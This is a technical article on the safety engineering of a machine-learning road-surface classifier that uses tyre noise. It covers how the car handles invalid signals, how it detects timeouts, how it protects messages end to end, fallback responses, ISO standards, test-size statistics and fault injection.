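- **NOTIFY** calls a function that tells the application about the invalid value. The module does not store the value, so the next read returns the last valid one, or the initial value if no signal has arrived yet.
- **REPLACE** substitutes the signal's initial value and then processes it as if it had arrived over the network.

The result of REPLACE depends entirely on the initial value. If the last valid output was "dry" and an invalid value arrives, the chassis control reads the following:

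| Action | Initial value | Next value read |
|---|---|---|
| NOTIFY | any | "dry", with a separate notification |
| REPLACE | "dry" | **"dry"**, with no sign that anything is wrong |
| REPLACE | "not dry" | "not dry", as if the classifier had reported it |
| REPLACE | same as the invalid value | "invalid" |

The configuration in the second row could easily occur by accident. The initial value is 0 unless developers change it, so assigning 0 to the "dry" class is enough to cause it. NOTIFY is safe only if the application responds to the notification, because a function that just reads the signal will continue to get "dry".

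AUTOSAR explicitly allows a signal's initial value to equal its invalid value. This is the safest option for a function that reads the signal regularly, because the function then also reads "invalid" between start-up and the first message.

A class and its status field should be in the same signal group, which the module sends and receives as a unit. Otherwise, a receiver might combine an old class with a new status. But if any signal in the group has its configured invalid value, NOTIFY stores none of the group's signals, and REPLACE resets all of them to their initial values. Either way, the receiver loses the reason in the status field. Developers who need the reason can instead define "invalid" as an ordinary value of the class signal, which the module passes on unchanged.

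Design tools may offer different options from the communication module, whose setting for invalid values allows only NOTIFY and REPLACE. MathWorks' *Signal Invalidation* documents a block for AUTOSAR models with three policies. Keep outputs the last valid value, Replace outputs an initial value, and DontInvalidate leaves the input unchanged. NOTIFY is the closest to Keep, but it includes a notification, which MathWorks does not mention. The block also connects directly to the sender's output, whereas NOTIFY and REPLACE take effect at the receiver. If the documentation is taken literally, Keep would put an outdated "dry" on the network with nothing to mark it as outdated. Developers should therefore check what the generated code actually sends.

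### Detecting silence

The AUTOSAR module can also monitor deadlines. If no message arrives in time, it keeps the last value (NONE, the default), returns to the initial value (REPLACE) or uses a separate substitute (SUBSTITUTE). If developers leave out the timeout, the module does not monitor the signal. Developers must set the timeout for the first message after start-up separately.

The timer normally checks only that a message arrives, not what values it contains. A message with an invalid value therefore restarts the timer just as one with "dry" would, so a timeout does not replace the check for invalid values.

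This also causes a problem when several signals share a message. For example, a message might contain both the road class and the outside temperature. If the classifier hangs, the temperature software keeps working, so the message keeps arriving and the timer never expires. Developers can prevent this with an update-bit, which shows whether the sender has written a new value. A signal with an update-bit has its own timer.

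### Intact messages and correct answers

Interference or a faulty chip can change a message in transit. With end-to-end protection, the sender adds control data to each message and the receiver checks it. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) describes protection profiles that combine a counter, an identifier and a checksum. The counter increases with every message, and the identifier shows which data the message should contain. The checksum is a number the sender calculates from the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results.

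| Problem | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| Interference changes "not dry" to "dry" | The checksum does not match |
| A message is lost | The counter jumps from 7 to 9 |
| The network delivers an old message again | The counter stays at 7 |
| Data from another sender arrives | The identifier is wrong |
| The classifier labels a wet road "dry" | **Not detected** |

In the last row, the sender calculates a correct checksum for a wrong classification. The protection begins after the classifier has decided, so it can show that the message is the one the sender sent, but not that the classification is correct. An "invalid" that should have been "dry" also passes the check.

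AUTOSAR's end-to-end protocol specification, release R24-11, describes these mechanisms as adequate for communication with requirements up to ASIL D. This rating does not cover the classifier. Developers must also show that the profile they choose detects enough errors in their own network. For example, an 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so about one in 256 randomly scrambled messages would match by chance. With a 32-bit checksum, about one in four billion would match.

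The protection also relies on messages being sent at regular intervals, because a receiver can detect a delay only if it has an expected arrival time. It only gives the receiver a result, which the receiver must act on. A chassis control should use its dry-road settings only if the end-to-end check succeeds, the classification is recent and the value is "dry". Otherwise, it should use its cautious settings.

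If a gateway that passes messages from one network to another calculated a new checksum for a damaged message, the damage would become undetectable. The change history of AUTOSAR's *Specification of SW-C End-to-End Communication Protection Library* (2025) lists functions, added in 2019, that reproduce a detected error in the outgoing message so that the final receiver can detect it too.

### Holding the last valid value

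After an invalid output, the receiving function can hold the last valid value, substitute a safe default, reduce what it does, or warn the driver.

Holding "dry" defeats the purpose of the invalid output. Suppose a car drives at 100 km/h from dry asphalt onto a wet stretch covered with leaves. The classifier does not recognise the sound, outputs "invalid" for four seconds and then outputs "not dry". If the chassis control holds "dry" during those four seconds, the car travels 111 metres with dry-road settings. It behaves as if the classifier had kept outputting "dry", even though the classifier and its monitor both worked correctly.

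Holding the last valid value is risky because a change of surface makes an invalid output more likely, and that is when the held value is most likely to be wrong. Holding would be reasonable if invalid outputs occurred only at random, for instance when a stone hits the wheel housing. For this function, the receiver can still hold "not dry" indefinitely, since the error would be conservative.

If brief interruptions cause too many changes of settings, the receiver can hold "dry" for a short time, such as 100 milliseconds. But if the outputs alternate between "dry" and "invalid", each "dry" restarts this period and the car keeps its dry-road settings indefinitely. To prevent this, the receiver can also count invalid outputs and, for example, abandon "dry" when more than three of the last ten outputs were invalid.

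### Substituting a safe default

When the signal is invalid, chassis control substitutes "not dry". The receiving function should make this substitution itself, because another function that uses the signal, such as emergency braking, may need a different value.

### Reducing the function

*Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car that adapts its driving style to the passenger's stress. One neural network estimates stress from measurements such as heart rate and skin conductance, and another selects the driving style. The relaxed style requires no help from the passenger, but the sport style may require a passenger who is alert and calm enough to take over. So the hazardous error is to classify a stressed passenger as calm.

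When the situation is uncertain, the car removes the sport style. The second network can then choose only among styles that are safe for any passenger, so a wrong stress estimate affects only comfort. The car treats unknown conditions as unsafe. It allows the sport style only in conditions where tests have shown the stress network to be accurate and robust enough, and it can recognise some of these conditions from simple signals such as its location.

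Removing the option is safer than substituting "stressed" for the uncertain estimate, because safety would then depend on the second network responding correctly to the substitute. A fixed restriction on the permitted styles works regardless of which style that network selects.

Bacciu and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no test of the complete system. They also assume that the automated driving is safe. If the estimate becomes uncertain while the car is already in the sport style, the car must be able to return to the relaxed style without the passenger's help, because the passenger may not be able to take over.

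### Warning the driver

Warning the driver is a poor response to a single invalid output. A classifier that gives ten outputs per second and marks 2% of them invalid produces 12 invalid outputs a minute, and drivers would ignore a lamp that flickered that often. The car could instead display a message once the outputs have been invalid for a minute, which may mean that mud covers the microphone, but the chassis control would need to switch to its cautious settings long before then.

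### A worked time budget

The complete response has to finish within the fault tolerant time interval, before a hazardous event becomes possible. In this example, which uses invented figures, the interval is 1,000 milliseconds from the moment the tyres reach the water. The classifier analyses the sound in separate windows of 200 milliseconds.

The window in progress at that moment contains both dry and wet sound, so the engineers assume that it still produces "dry". In the worst case, this window has only just begun. The classifier then needs one or more windows of purely wet sound, depending on how many "invalid" or "not dry" results in a row it takes to withdraw "dry":

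| Step | One result | Two results | Three results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the mixed window | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Windows of wet sound | 200 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| Calculation | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Wait for the next message | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Chassis control reads and reacts | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Suspension changes its setting | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| **Total** | **680 ms** | **880 ms** | **1,080 ms** |
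| Distance at 100 km/h | 19 m | 24 m | 30 m |

The engineers can require two results but not three. With two, 120 milliseconds remain, enough to cover five lost messages in a row but not a receiver that holds "dry" for another 200 milliseconds. If the sender indicated an invalid output by stopping its messages, and the receiver had a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the total would rise to 960 milliseconds.

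Detection takes 630 of the 880 milliseconds, so a faster network would make little difference. Windows of 100 milliseconds would save 300 milliseconds but give the classifier less sound to judge. If the classifier misclassifies the wet sound as dry, "dry" stays in effect and the car misses the deadline however fast the rest of the chain is.

### Returning to normal more slowly

The chassis control should need more evidence to leave its cautious settings than to enter them. Suppose that one second of wet road alternates with one second of dry road, and that two results are enough to switch settings in either direction. The cautious settings could take effect as late as 0.88 seconds into each wet patch and end 0.88 seconds into the next dry one, so the car would use its dry-road settings for most of each wet patch and its cautious settings for most of each dry one.

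If the chassis control instead requires 25 "dry" results in a row, which take five seconds, it stays cautious from the first patch until the road is continuously dry. This lowers availability. If each window on a dry road has an independent 2% chance of producing another result, a run of 25 takes 33 windows on average, or 6.6 seconds.

The chassis control also has no deadline for leaving the cautious settings, so it can wait until the car is driving straight, which avoids an abrupt change in a bend.

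A filter in the communication software can block the return to a valid value. AUTOSAR lets a receiver discard values that do not differ from the previous one. With NOTIFY, an invalid value bypasses this filter, so the filter compares the next valid value with the last valid one. If "dry" arrives before and after the invalid value, the filter discards the second "dry" as unchanged. A chassis control that counts "dry" results should not use this filter.

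### How the invalid signal can fail

The invalid signal is itself a safety mechanism, and it can fail in ways that look like normal operation:

| Failure | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at valid | Because of a programming mistake, the sender never writes "invalid" | Start every cycle with "invalid" and write a class only after all checks have passed |
| Stale | The classifier hangs and the network repeats the last "dry" | Add a counter that only a completed classification can increase |
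| Overwritten by a default | The receiver's software replaces "invalid" with an initial value that means "dry" | Make the initial value equal to the invalid value in every receiving control unit |
| Ignored by one receiver | A function reads the class but not the status | Overwrite the class too, and specify a response for every receiving function |

A signal stuck at valid is hard to notice, because a long series of valid outputs is normal on a familiar road. To detect this fault, the sender can transmit "invalid" after every start, and the receiver can reject "dry" until it has received that message. The receiver must not mistake its own initial value for the message, which is easy to do if the two are the same.

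The counter used for end-to-end protection does not always reveal stale data. In the example above, a new classification is ready every 200 milliseconds but a message goes out every 20, so ten messages in a row normally contain the same result. If a separate program sends these messages, their counter keeps rising after the classifier hangs. The receiver needs the classification counter to detect this, and it should reject "dry" if that counter has not changed for slightly more than 200 milliseconds.

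Stale data can also originate in the receiver. If a control unit turns off reception of a message, for example while changing operating mode, the AUTOSAR module switches off deadline monitoring for that message. A read then returns an error code with the last known value. A function that ignores the error code may keep using "dry" for as long as reception is off.

A receiving function can read the right field and still misinterpret it. If its program chooses cautious settings only when the value is "not dry", it will use dry-road settings when the value is "invalid". The program should instead use dry-road settings only when the value is "dry", and cautious settings otherwise. Because one function's correct response doesn't show that another will respond correctly, engineers have to inject each of these failures separately for every function that uses the signal.

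## Verifying the classifier and its fallback under safety standards

Before releasing a function that relies on a classifier, developers need evidence for three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

| Claim | Example for tyre noise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous errors that get past every check are rare enough | The monitor seldom accepts a "dry" on a wet road | Tests on labelled recordings |
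| The invalid signal works when needed | Mud covers the microphone and the chassis control abandons its dry-road settings in time | Fault injection |
| The safe response is in fact safe | The car stays stable with cautious settings, and while it switches to them in a bend | Vehicle tests |

No single standard covers all three.

### ISO 26262: hardware, software and the fallback path

ISO 26262 covers most of the path an invalid signal takes, including the processor, the communication software and the chassis control program. For software, it prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) gives coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection as examples, and explains that the choice of methods depends on the ASIL.

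For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, and for ASIL B and C, less than once in 10 million hours. Misclassifications do not count towards these targets, so a classifier that mislabels one wet road in fifty can run on a chip that meets the ASIL D target.

ASIL decomposition splits a requirement between independent elements. An ASIL B requirement can become two ASIL A requirements, or one at ASIL B and one at QM. Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself.

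This condition means that two imperfect tyre-noise classifiers developed to ASIL A do not add up to ASIL B, because neither satisfies the requirement alone. The same applies to sensors in a simplified example from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work on a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In the example, a camera, a radar and a lidar vote on whether to brake. Each sometimes misses an obstacle, so all three keep the full ASIL.

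A limit in the receiving function can meet the condition. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could steer so hard that no driver could correct it, a hazard rated ASIL D. A simple cap on the steering force prevents this without using a camera. The driver can probably correct the weaker remaining steering errors, so these usually need only QM. The limits in the earlier version of the tyre-noise function had a similar effect.

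### ISO 21448: triggering conditions and acceptance criteria

To address functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as a thin film of water on very smooth asphalt. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and developers test the known hazardous ones and search for unknown ones. Suppose tests show that the hazardous error rate is at most 0.1% on known surfaces, but surfaces the developers did not consider make up 1% of driving on non-dry roads. If the classifier is always wrong on those, its overall rate could reach about 1.1%. A tenfold improvement on the known surfaces would lower this only to about 1.0%, so the developers would gain more by searching for new surfaces or making the car's response to them safe.

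The developers set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the remaining risk, instead of an ASIL. For weak steering errors in the lane-keeping example, Werling and colleagues suggest a criterion of one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours, a rate that field tests can demonstrate. For automated vehicles, they criticise the standard because it calls for developers to break a vehicle-level criterion down into component requirements without explaining how.

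### ISO/PAS 8800: from vehicle requirements to evidence about the model

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to refine the vehicle's safety requirements into AI safety requirements and justify that these are sufficient. They must also define architectural or development measures that reduce the risk from the AI component's errors, and provide an argument that these measures are effective.

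If the component does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, the developers of a tyre-noise classifier might report that it stays within the limit on hazardous errors for water but not for snow. The chassis-control team could then ignore a "dry" result whenever the outside temperature is below 3 °C.

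Hawkins also lists requirements for testing. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers must test components both alone and as part of the integrated system. A final validation has to confirm that the integrated system meets the vehicle's safety requirements.

ISO's contents list for the specification also includes sections on restricting output insufficiencies, metrics and threshold design, and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. ISO lists output insufficiencies separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors, so the term appears to cover wrong answers from an intact model.

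Werling and colleagues identify two gaps in the specification. It assumes that someone has already derived a numerical requirement for the AI component, and its implementation methods are the same for every integrity level.

### Standards in preparation

Several of these documents are changing. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that gives guidance rather than requirements for all industries. Its table of contents includes redundancy, the limits of test coverage, and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

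A planned specification, TS 22440, will add requirements. ISO and IEC deleted a single-document project, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, on 6 May 2024 and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* the same day. The comment period for a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a document to use with existing functional safety standards.

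At least two parts of the third edition of ISO 26262 have reached the ballot stage. Part 8 and the draft guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, both entered the ballot on 14 October 2026, and voting should end in early January 2027. Both drafts still exclude nominal performance, which suggests that the new edition will leave misclassification to other standards. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* had forecast this ballot for late 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028, so publication may also come earlier than forecast.

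ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposal for another publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave the details of machine learning to later parts. Both are at an early stage, so developers will probably work with the 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 for some time. Work on a separate report with worked examples, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

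### How many tests a target requires

If a classifier has a hazardous error rate *p*, the probability that it makes no such error in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after *n* error-free tests is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3.

| Hazardous error rate to demonstrate | Independent tests without an error |
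|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 3 in a trillion | 1 trillion |

The last row comes from applying an hourly hardware target to a classifier. At ten classifications a second, a car makes 36,000 an hour and 360 billion in ten million hours, so one hazardous error in that time is a rate of about 3 in a trillion. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million error-free hours of testing, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one car. No test set is close to that size, and a single error would raise the required number of tests by more than half.

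### Lowering the burden on the classifier

Most wrong classifications do not lead to a loss of control, so a target for the vehicle need not apply to every output. Suppose that the acceptance criterion is one loss of control per ten million hours because of a wrong "dry". A wrong "dry" matters only when a driver needs the missing grip, for example in a fast bend on a wet road. If *f* is the hourly frequency of such moments and *s* the probability that dry-road settings then cause a loss of control, the tolerable probability of a wrong "dry" at such a moment is

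*q* = 10⁻⁷ / (*f* × *s*).

With invented values for *f* and *s*, the burden falls as follows:

| What the developers take into account | Tolerable rate | Independent tests without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every wrong "dry" counts as a loss of control | 3 in a trillion | 1 trillion |
| Exposure: a critical moment occurs once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Limited settings: only one wrong "dry" in ten then causes a loss of control | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
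| Voting: two independent sensors must both report "dry" | 3 in 100 per sensor | about 95 per sensor |

A test programme could verify the target in the second and third rows, but only if the developers have data for *f* and *s*. They also have to check that the factors are independent. For example, a wet road that sounds dry may also look dry, so drivers may take bends faster where the classifier fails. Developers should not apply exposure to the hourly target for an ASIL, because the ASIL already includes it.

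The fourth row is the least dependable. If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, each sensor can be wrong at most 0.4% of the time, and showing this takes about 760 error-free tests per sensor.

Werling and colleagues calculate such a target, using illustrative numbers, for a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They assume that a car meets this situation once in 50 hours, that it hits the vehicle if it does not react, and that one in ten such crashes is fatal. With a budget of one death per billion hours, the system can fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Even so, the ISO 26262 table gives the requirement only ASIL B.

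They estimate that testing the whole system would take about two million successful encounters to support this figure, and propose the vote between three sensors instead. In a simpler example, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. The expected miss probability after *k* misses in *n* encounters is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate.

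The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which a test of 1,000 encounters cannot confirm. If two sensors missed the same pedestrian in one encounter out of 20,000, the system would fail almost five times as often as predicted. A test of 1,000 encounters would still have a 95% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis. The channels in their design use different sensing principles and separate training data, which makes joint failures less likely but leaves their frequency unknown.

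### Why consecutive samples count for less

Consecutive sounds tend to share their errors, so ten classifications a second provide much less evidence than the totals suggest. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If each drive contributes *m* outputs and the errors within a drive have correlation ρ, then *n* outputs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, this gives:

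| Ten outputs a second for 100 hours | Outputs | Equivalent independent outputs | Upper bound after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every output were independent | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 0.8 in a million |
| 100 drives of one hour | 3.6 million | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 drives of six minutes | 3.6 million | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The shorter drives provide ten times as much evidence for the same driving time, but only if they differ in roads, tyres and weather. A thousand drives around the same test track would not provide that gain. The correlation is hard to estimate when a test finds few or no errors, and developers who cannot justify a low value should count each drive as one test.

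### Testing the classifier

The hazardous error rate of a tyre-noise classifier is calculated only from recordings of non-dry roads, so even a million recordings of dry asphalt would not help estimate it. The test set needs enough recordings of each non-dry surface. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, recommends measuring error rates for each operating scenario and having a separate team specify and collect the test data.

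Hawkins follows a similar approach for the stop-sign detector. People who did not develop the model create the test set and add images of extreme operating conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase artificial haze until the model fails its requirement. The chosen model tolerates haze up to 0.5 on the test's scale. The vehicle function cannot use that limit until someone determines how it relates to visibility in real fog.

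The detector must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. A single score makes models easy to compare, but a model with fewer false detections could score well despite missing more signs. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies the underlying requirements. It would be simpler to also test the limit on missed signs directly.

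To test ambiguous inputs, the developers can record roads as they dry and measure the water film with a separate instrument. While any water remains, both "not dry" and "invalid" pass the test, and "dry" fails it. People labelling these recordings by ear might make the same mistakes as the classifier.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar inputs, the developers can leave a whole surface out of training. They might train the classifier without snow, test it on snow, and repeat for mud and leaves. The National Academies suggest gradually increasing the number of unfamiliar types used in training, then extrapolating the novelty detector's error rate. They caution that this works only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

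A classifier may also have learned a shortcut. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If a tyre-noise team made all its wet-road recordings with one car, the classifier might have learned to recognise that car. Testing other cars on the same wet roads would reveal this.

Finally, the developers should repeat the tests on the control unit the vehicle will use. Software often stores numbers less precisely there than on the computers used for training. An eight-bit score has steps of about 0.004, too coarse for the thresholds of 0.990 and 0.995 in the earlier invalid-output example.

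### Fault injection

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately cause a fault and measure the response. This is the main way to test the invalid signal, since the faults that should trigger it may not occur by chance during a test programme. For the tyre-noise function, the tests could include:

| Injected fault | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| Cover or disconnect the microphone | The classifier reports "invalid" |
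| Stop the classifier just after it has reported "dry" | The receiver notices the unchanged classification counter |
| Stop the monitor but leave the classifier running | The classifier can no longer report "dry" |
| Send "invalid" while the car is driving on a dry road | Every receiving function takes its specified action |
| Replace "invalid" with "dry" after the sender has calculated the checksum | The receiver rejects the message |
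| Change random bits in the network's weights | The answer stays correct, or a check reports the damage |

For every row, the chassis control must also reach its cautious settings before the deadline if the road is wet. Engineers should vary when they inject the fault, because a fault that occurs just after a message is sent takes longer to reach the receiver than one that occurs just before.

The last row connects a test result to the hourly hardware target. A network with one million eight-bit weights has eight million bits, too many to test each one with every recording. Suppose engineers change 3,000 randomly chosen bits, one at a time, while replaying wet-road recordings, and none of the changes causes an undetected wrong "dry". With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of such changes would cause one for these recordings. If such a change occurs once in a million hours, it causes an undetected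 wrong "dry" at most once in a billion hours.

Multiplying the rates works here because engineers can estimate from physical data how often bits change. They have no comparable data on how often a car will encounter a surface that the recordings don't include.

### Testing the safe response in the vehicle

Vehicle tests have to examine the car's response to an invalid signal separately from the classifier. Engineers can force the signal to "invalid" on a test track and drive with cautious settings on water, snow and leaves. They should also force it to "invalid" in the middle of a fast bend and measure how far the car strays from its path.

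A second series of tests measures the total response time. The car drives from dry asphalt onto a watered surface, and instruments record when the tyres reach the water and when the suspension has changed. The time varies between runs because it depends on how much of the classifier's current window remains when the tyres reach the water. If 59 independent runs all meet the deadline, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would.

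Tests of responses that rely on people usually have smaller samples. If 20 test drivers all keep control after an unexpected switch, the result supports only the claim that at least 86% of comparable drivers would. Test drivers also expect something to happen, which makes them more attentive than drivers on an ordinary trip.

A function without a safe default needs these tests for each situation in which its response may differ. For a driverless taxi, these situations would include stopping with a person near or under the car.

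### Field monitoring

After release, a fleet can collect the driving hours that a test programme could not. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year, they total 30 million hours in the first year. But the manufacturer can count only the hazardous errors it detects. If it can detect half of them and finds none in that time, the upper bound on the error rate is two per ten million hours, compared with one if it could detect them all. Useful signs of an error include stability control intervening or wipers running continuously while the classifier reports "dry".

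The rate of invalid outputs is easier to monitor because measuring it doesn't require knowing the true road surface. A rise can indicate a defective microphone or a changed road surface, but a fall also needs investigation. If the rate drops from 2% to 0.1% after a software update, the classifier may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped working.

Werling and colleagues describe temporarily deactivating automated driving on certain stretches of road as one possible reaction. For the longer term, the National Academies recommend that developers continually collect data on new situations, retrain the model and extend the rest of the system to handle them.

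Retraining weakens the evidence from earlier driving, because the new model may misclassify wet roads that the old one classified correctly. Developers should rerun the full test set and compare the errors on each surface, rather than accept the new model because its average performance has improved. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

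### Numerical targets or qualitative argument

Engineers disagree about how much weight a safety case should give to numbers. Burton, who led the published safety work on tyre noise, argued in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that learned components need statistical arguments about their remaining failures. Werling and colleagues add that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. A number lets a team compare two designs and decide in advance when testing may stop. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) therefore emphasises breaking system-level targets down into numerical requirements for components.

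The main objection is that a precise number can rest on a poor assumption. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd analyse this using a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Dow. The first two levels concern random variation and statistical confidence. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether the developers understand the system and its surroundings well enough to calculate probabilities at all. A larger sample of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not resolve uncertainty at the third and fourth levels.

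They place the evidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs on the third and fourth levels because such inputs are rare and hard to define. One of their remedies is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not, and does not need a complete definition of a pedestrian.

Burton and Herd acknowledge that when a safety case combines measurements with qualitative arguments, the remaining risk is often unclear, and estimating it depends on expert judgement. They conclude that developers need both kinds of evidence and must keep refining the safety case after release.

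*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that if only test results count towards a numerical target, manufacturers may be unable to justify useful systems. It proposes a mathematical model that also counts other evidence. This is reasonable for evidence that developers can measure, such as how often a car leaves its intended operating conditions. But it would be misleading to turn an expert's confidence in a monitor into a tenfold reduction of the error rate.

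The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the components' statistical assumptions discount rare events. They call for verified accuracy across the full range of operating conditions. A low average error rate would not meet that requirement, nor would a persuasive description of the development process.

How well either kind of evidence can support a safety argument also depends on the task. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* argues that the complexity of the environment, the data and the model limits how well developers can argue for safety. Classifying tyre noise with a few prototypes is one of the easier cases, and recognising pedestrians in a city is much harder.

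The most defensible approach is for developers to give a number for every error rate they can measure and a qualitative argument for why that number applies on the road. For a classifier based on tyre noise, they could claim that the hazardous error rate is at most 0.1% on each listed surface, with 95% confidence, based on 3,000 independent drives per surface without an error. They would then have to justify the list of surfaces and the independence of the drives, and explain why limits in the chassis control keep the car safe on unlisted surfaces.
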